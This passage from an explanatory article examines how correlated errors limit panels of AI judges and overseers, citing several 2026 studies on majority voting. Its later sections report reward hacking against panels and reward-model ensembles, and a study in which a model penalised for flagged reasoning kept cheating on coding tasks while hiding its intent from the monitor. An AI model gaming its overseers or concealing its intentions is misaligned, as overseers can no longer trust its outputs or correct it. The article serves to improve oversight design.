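In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much such overlap weakens a panel. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, labelled pairs of sentences by whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had also labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct. On 1,000 pairs from the MNLI dataset, the average phi between judges was 0.391, which gives 2.18 effective votes.

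The judges were right 67.5 percent of the time on average, and the best of them, Qwen3-32B, was right 71.8 percent of the time. Their majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, 0.2 points more than Qwen3-32B alone. Kohli also simulated judges that had the same error rates as the real ones at each of three levels of difficulty but erred independently, and their majority was right about 94 percent of the time. Some of the 22-point gap between the real and simulated majorities may reflect difficulty that the simulation missed, because it measured difficulty by how much the human labellers disagreed, and a pair that people find easy can still be hard for models.

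All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, though fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. They chose the same wrong label on 29 of those pairs. The panel was unanimous on 319 pairs in all, so its unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time. The independence formula predicts about 0.02 percent.

The best judge beat the panel on two other collections of sentence problems, by 84.2 to 77.7 percent on SNLI and by 91.2 to 88.7 percent on AlphaNLI. It also led by 95.5 to 92.7 percent on RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two answers. Kohli chose the best judge on the same items used for the comparison, which inflates its score. If nine judges were each right 89 percent of the time with a phi of 0.33, the top scorer on 1,000 items would score about 1.2 points above its true accuracy. That is enough to make the MNLI result uncertain but too little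 to explain the 6.5-point lead on SNLI. The best judge also differed by task. It was Qwen3-32B on MNLI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SNLI, so a designer who wants to rely on one judge needs test cases for each kind of question.

Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness barely changed the correlation. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised phi to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2 percent, whereas Li and Hai found that reasoning reduced the correlation on bad items. Choosing judges from different families helped little, since the average phi was about 0.44 within families and 0.39 between them. Each of the three most similar pairs combined judges from different families. Dropping one judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, raised the panel's accuracy by 1.3 points.

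Weighted voting brought almost no improvement on MNLI. Weighting judges by their accuracy gave 72.2 percent, but this method had little room to change the result. If the weights are the accuracies themselves, the four best judges have a combined weight of 2.78 and the five weakest 3.30, so the weights cannot overturn a five-to-four vote. A method that infers error rates from agreement alone scored 70.7 percent. Weights that accounted for correlations between judges closed about a fifth of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that expected of independent judges on RewardBench, but did worse than a simple majority on AlphaNLI.

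Kohli concludes that no weighting scheme can make up for so few effective votes. The experiments support this for the methods tested, but it doesn't follow in general from an effective number of 2.18, because panels with the same number can differ greatly in accuracy.

The paper also credits Austen-Smith and Banks with showing that correlated voters can do worse than individuals, but their article is about strategic voting by people whose signals are independent given the state. The claim is still true, as one of the three-advisor panels in the section on shared errors shows.

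### Three more panels and one clear success

Smaller models give a similar result. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, tested 16 openly available judges, including versions of Phi-4, Qwen3 and Llama 3, none with more than 14 billion parameters. Given a question, the reference answer and a student model's solution, each judge classified the solution as correct or incorrect. Across 64,824 judgments, the best judge was right 89.55 percent of the time. The best of the ten possible three-member juries drawn from the top five judges was right 89.61 percent of the time, which amounts to about 39 more correct judgments, but it used three times the computation.

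Debate lowered these judges' accuracy. Three copies of Qwen3-4B that criticised one another's verdicts were right 87.04 percent of the time, compared with 87.81 percent for one copy working alone. The best debate between different models scored 3.29 points below its strongest member. A program set the official verdicts, and Laddha and colleagues note that it may misread some answers. When it does, every judge that reads the answer correctly is marked wrong, so the program's mistake looks like an error the judges share.

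*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, the newest in these studies, on 305 four-option questions. The models had no access to documents. Their accuracies ranged from 57.7 to 90.5 percent and averaged 75 percent. A majority vote scored 84.3 percent, so the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 19 more questions correctly than the panel. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

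Manrique and colleagues attribute the panel's loss to correlated errors. Fifteen models with these accuracies would have had a correct majority more than 98 percent of the time if their errors had been independent. The wide range of ability also matters, because the 11 models that scored below 0.81 could together outvote the four that scored above 0.85. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, so the correct answer usually received some votes, but often too few to win.

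Only one of these panels clearly beat its best member. In *SynthAVE*, Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) asked seven models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 to Mistral Large 3, to judge whether a product description supported a stated fact, contradicted it or left it open. For instance, describing a laptop stand as having a "silver finish" supports the claim that it is silver but leaves its weight open. Each model judged 12,726 products with three different prompts, which made 21 votes per product. The majority was right 95.2 percent of the time, and the best single judge 92.1 percent.

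The reference labels are partly biased in the panel's favour. A program had generated each description along with a label, and Scarinci and colleagues accepted that label without review whenever the panel's majority agreed with it, which happened for 88.9 percent of the products. An expert then checked 400 of those labels and overturned 12, which implies that the panel and the label were both wrong on about 2.1 percent of all products. The panel's lead would disappear only if the best judge had been right on about three quarters of those products and had shared the panel's error on the rest. The true lead is therefore probably smaller than 3.1 points, but unlikely to be zero.

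In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three models judge whether the events in 1,189 prediction market questions had happened. The models were DeepSeek-V3, Llama-3.3-70B and an OpenAI model called GPT-5 nano in the paper's text and GPT-4o in its results tables. For each question, all three read the same retrieved documents. DeepSeek-V3, the best model, was right 82.42 percent of the time, compared with 82.93 percent for a simple majority vote and 83.43 percent for a vote weighted by confidence. After the models read one another's reasoning and voted again, accuracy fell to 76.11 percent.

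Kota calls the gain over the best model significant but does not test it. The published error rates and overlaps allow a rough check. By the rule for three advisors, all three models were wrong on 9.6 percent of the questions. The simple majority therefore corrected DeepSeek-V3 about 25 times and wrongly overruled it about 19 times. If each of these outcomes were a fair coin flip, a split at least that uneven would occur about 45 percent of the time. The weighted vote changed eight of the majority's verdicts, seven of them correctly, but its lead of 12 questions over DeepSeek-V3 could still be due to chance.

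### Why some panels beat their best member

The error correlation and the spread of accuracies do not predict these results by themselves:

| Test | Votes | Average phi | Average member | Best member | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 0.35 | not reported | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Colombian law (Manrique and colleagues) | 15 | not reported | 74.6% | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| RewardBench (Kohli) | 9 | 0.44 | not reported | 95.5% | 92.7% |
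| AlphaNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 0.33 | not reported | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Checking solutions (Laddha and colleagues) | 3 | not reported | 89.27% | 89.55% | 89.61% |
| MNLI (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 67.5% | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Prediction markets (Kota) | 3 | 0.60 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 82.9% |
| Product facts (Scarinci and colleagues) | 21 | 0.36 | 88.0% | 92.1% | 95.2% |

In every test that reports an average, the panel beat its average member. The SNLI and product panels had almost the same phi, but the SNLI panel scored 6.5 points below its best member, while the product panel scored 3.1 points above its best. The product judges' accuracies ranged from 76 to 92 percent, so a panel with some weak members can still outperform its best member.

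A panel outperforms its best member only if the majority is right more often than that member when they disagree. On the product facts, the best judge erred on 7.9 percent of cases, and the other judges must have corrected at least two fifths of those errors to give the panel its lead. On the law questions, the majority must have wrongly overruled Gemini 3.1 Pro at least 19 times.

The results probably differ because one task supplies the answer in the text and the other requires models to recall it. A product description contains everything a judge needs, so a weaker model can notice a word that a stronger one overlooked. Weaker models may all lack the knowledge to answer a legal question from memory, and they then tend to choose the same attractive wrong option. This explanation fits the two studies, but nobody has tested it by varying the source of the answer while keeping the panel the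 same. The panel also lost on SNLI, even though those sentence problems contain all the necessary text.

The voting rule matters too. Requiring a majority wasted most of the jurors' findings in *Reasoning Jury*. The panel in *A Jury, Not an Electorate* beat its best member only when it used several sampled answers from each model.

None of the tests in the table includes the flagship models of autumn 2026. The law test comes closest, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, but it also includes much weaker models and doesn't report a vote among the best few. A designer building a panel of today's strongest models has to measure the overlap again.

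### Copies of an overseer

More copies of one model add little to a panel of overseers. Li and Hai found repeated samples from the same model to be almost perfectly correlated, and changing the prompt helps only somewhat. In the product study, judges built on the same model had an average phi of 0.53, which keeps the effective number of votes below 1/0.53, or about 1.9, no matter how many prompts a designer writes for that model. With three votes, Scarinci and colleagues got an average accuracy of 91.8 percent from three models with one prompt each and 89.9 percent from one model with three prompts.

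Copies of a model can catch errors that vary from run to run, but not an error that the model makes every time. Ten approvals from ten copies may therefore provide about as much evidence as one, so a safety report should give the number of distinct models behind a verdict as well as the number of votes.

### Overseers that share the system's blind spots

An overseer's errors may also overlap with those of the system it checks. Suppose both answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is wrong with probability e, and the overseer approves any answer that matches its own. It then misses a share of the system's errors equal to

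e + phi · (1 − e).

If e is 0.1 and their errors are independent, the overseer misses 10 percent of the system's errors. If their errors are correlated with a phi of 0.4, it misses 46 percent, even though it still answers 90 percent of all questions correctly. A panel made of copies of that overseer would miss the same 46 percent. An overseer's general accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how well it catches a particular system's errors.

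Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used one model as a judge, treating its answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Judges also understated the accuracy of models stronger than themselves, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves.

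The problem remains when the judge comes from another company. Goel and colleagues had nine judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted for the models' accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from a small model in its own family and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the correct answers were known, the small model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

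Differences between models can also help when one trains another. In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues used small models to label training data for larger ones, across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1 to 82.5 percent, above the small models' 79.2 percent. They gained most on tasks where the two models' errors overlapped least. This last finding is a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its ability.

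A designer can test for shared blind spots by collecting outputs that a source outside the panel has judged wrong and counting how many each overseer catches. The test should also include correct outputs, because otherwise an overseer that rejects everything would get a perfect score. A weaker overseer that catches errors the others miss may be a better choice for the panel than a stronger one that doesn't.

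### When training changes the cases

All these measurements describe a fixed set of cases. If a developer trains a system to win a panel's approval, the system's outputs change, and the panel's accuracy changes with them.

Suppose that at first 60 percent of a system's outputs are good, 39 percent are plainly bad, and 1 percent are bad in a way that most of the panel misses. The panel approves 95 percent of the good outputs, 5 percent of the plainly bad ones and all of the last kind. In each round, the developer keeps the approved outputs and trains the system to produce the same mixture:

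| Rounds of training | Good outputs | Outputs the panel approves | Panel's verdicts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 94% |
| 20 | 96% | 95% | 91% |
| 50 | 82% | 96% | 78% |
| 100 | 26% | 99% | 25% |

Training helps at first, because the plainly bad outputs disappear almost at once. Then outputs that exploit the panel's blind spot become more common, because the panel approves all of them but only 95 percent of the good ones. The approval rate rises throughout, so a developer who watches only that number will think the system is steadily improving. The panel was 94 percent accurate on the original mix of outputs, but the system no longer produces that mix.

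Adding members to the panel can slow this drift if their errors on good outputs are independent, because the majority then rejects fewer good outputs and flawed outputs have less of an advantage. But the blind spot remains as long as most members share it.

Researchers have studied this problem with *reward models*, which predict how people would rate an answer and whose scores developers use in training. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether combining several reward models makes them harder for the system being trained to exploit. The ensembles did better than single reward models, and those whose members had separate initial training runs did better than those whose members differed only in the final stage. But systems could still exploit the ensembles, because all the members sometimes made the same error. For example, they overvalued answers formatted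 as lists, so the trained systems learned to write more lists.

Later work has looked for the blind spots directly. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find poor answers that a reward model scores highly, then added those answers to the reward model's training data. This made the reward model harder to exploit. The method is also useful for a panel, though it can repair only the weaknesses that the search finds.

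In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2025) start with a score that tracks the true goal on an initial system's behaviour. They call it reward hacking when training on that score makes the system worse at the true goal than it was at the start. They propose penalising the system for moving far from its initial behaviour. In the table, the developer would stop nearer to round 20 than to round 100.

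A system can also learn to hide what an overseer looks for. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) used a monitor that read a model's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. Penalising the model too much in training for reasoning the monitor flagged taught it to keep cheating without stating its intention. The experiment used one monitor, but a panel whose members all read the same reasoning would face the same difficulty.

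A developer should therefore keep some overseers out of training and use them only for testing. These overseers are informative only if they don't share the training panel's blind spots, so the developer must still have people judge a sample of recent cases or check the sample against outside evidence. The sample should include outputs that the panel approved unanimously, since a system trained for approval will tend to produce outputs of that kind. The developer should repeat this check as training proceeds.

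### People and separate evidence

Adding people to a panel of AI models can help because people can make different errors, but there is little evidence of how much it helps. Kohli estimates that human labellers would supply 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, about twice as many as the nine models. The method favours people in two ways. Kohli draws each simulated person's label independently from the answers that people gave to that item, and defines the correct answer as the one most people chose, so a misconception shared by most people never counts as an error. The Dutch mammogram study in the previous section is better evidence that people and AI systems can miss different things, although its mixed pair also recalled more women.

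A designer may want people to review only the doubtful cases, because their time is scarce. In Kota's test, the three models agreed on about 82 percent of the questions, and the published figures imply that they were all wrong on about 12 percent of those. Unanimity alone was therefore a poor reason to skip human review. The models agreed with high confidence on 47 percent of the questions, and the panel was right on 97.87 percent of those. Sending people only the remaining questions would cut their work by about half, but roughly 12 wrong verdicts would go unchecked. In the product study, by contrast, the expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none, although that result is still consistent with an error rate of up to about 3 percent. Designers therefore need to measure how reliable unanimous verdicts are for each task.

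As with juries, new evidence may help a panel of models more than another member who sees only the old evidence. In the law test, two of the hardest questions referred to a government resolution that the models had not seen. A sixteenth model would be no better placed to answer them than the first fifteen unless it had the resolution, in which case even a mediocre model might answer correctly.

Suppose three copies of an AI reviewer read a program's code and together catch 80 percent of unsafe releases. A fourth copy would barely change that figure. Adding a test that runs the program and catches 60 percent of unsafe releases would raise it to 1 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 92 percent, if the two methods miss cases independently and either one can block a release. The test would also increase false alarms. If each method wrongly blocks 5 percent of safe releases, together they block nearly 10 percent.

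The same reasoning applies to a human reviewer. A reviewer who reads only an AI system's summary of a case cannot notice what it leaves out. The designer should therefore give the reviewer the original material and, as with any other member, record the reviewer's verdict before showing them the panel's.
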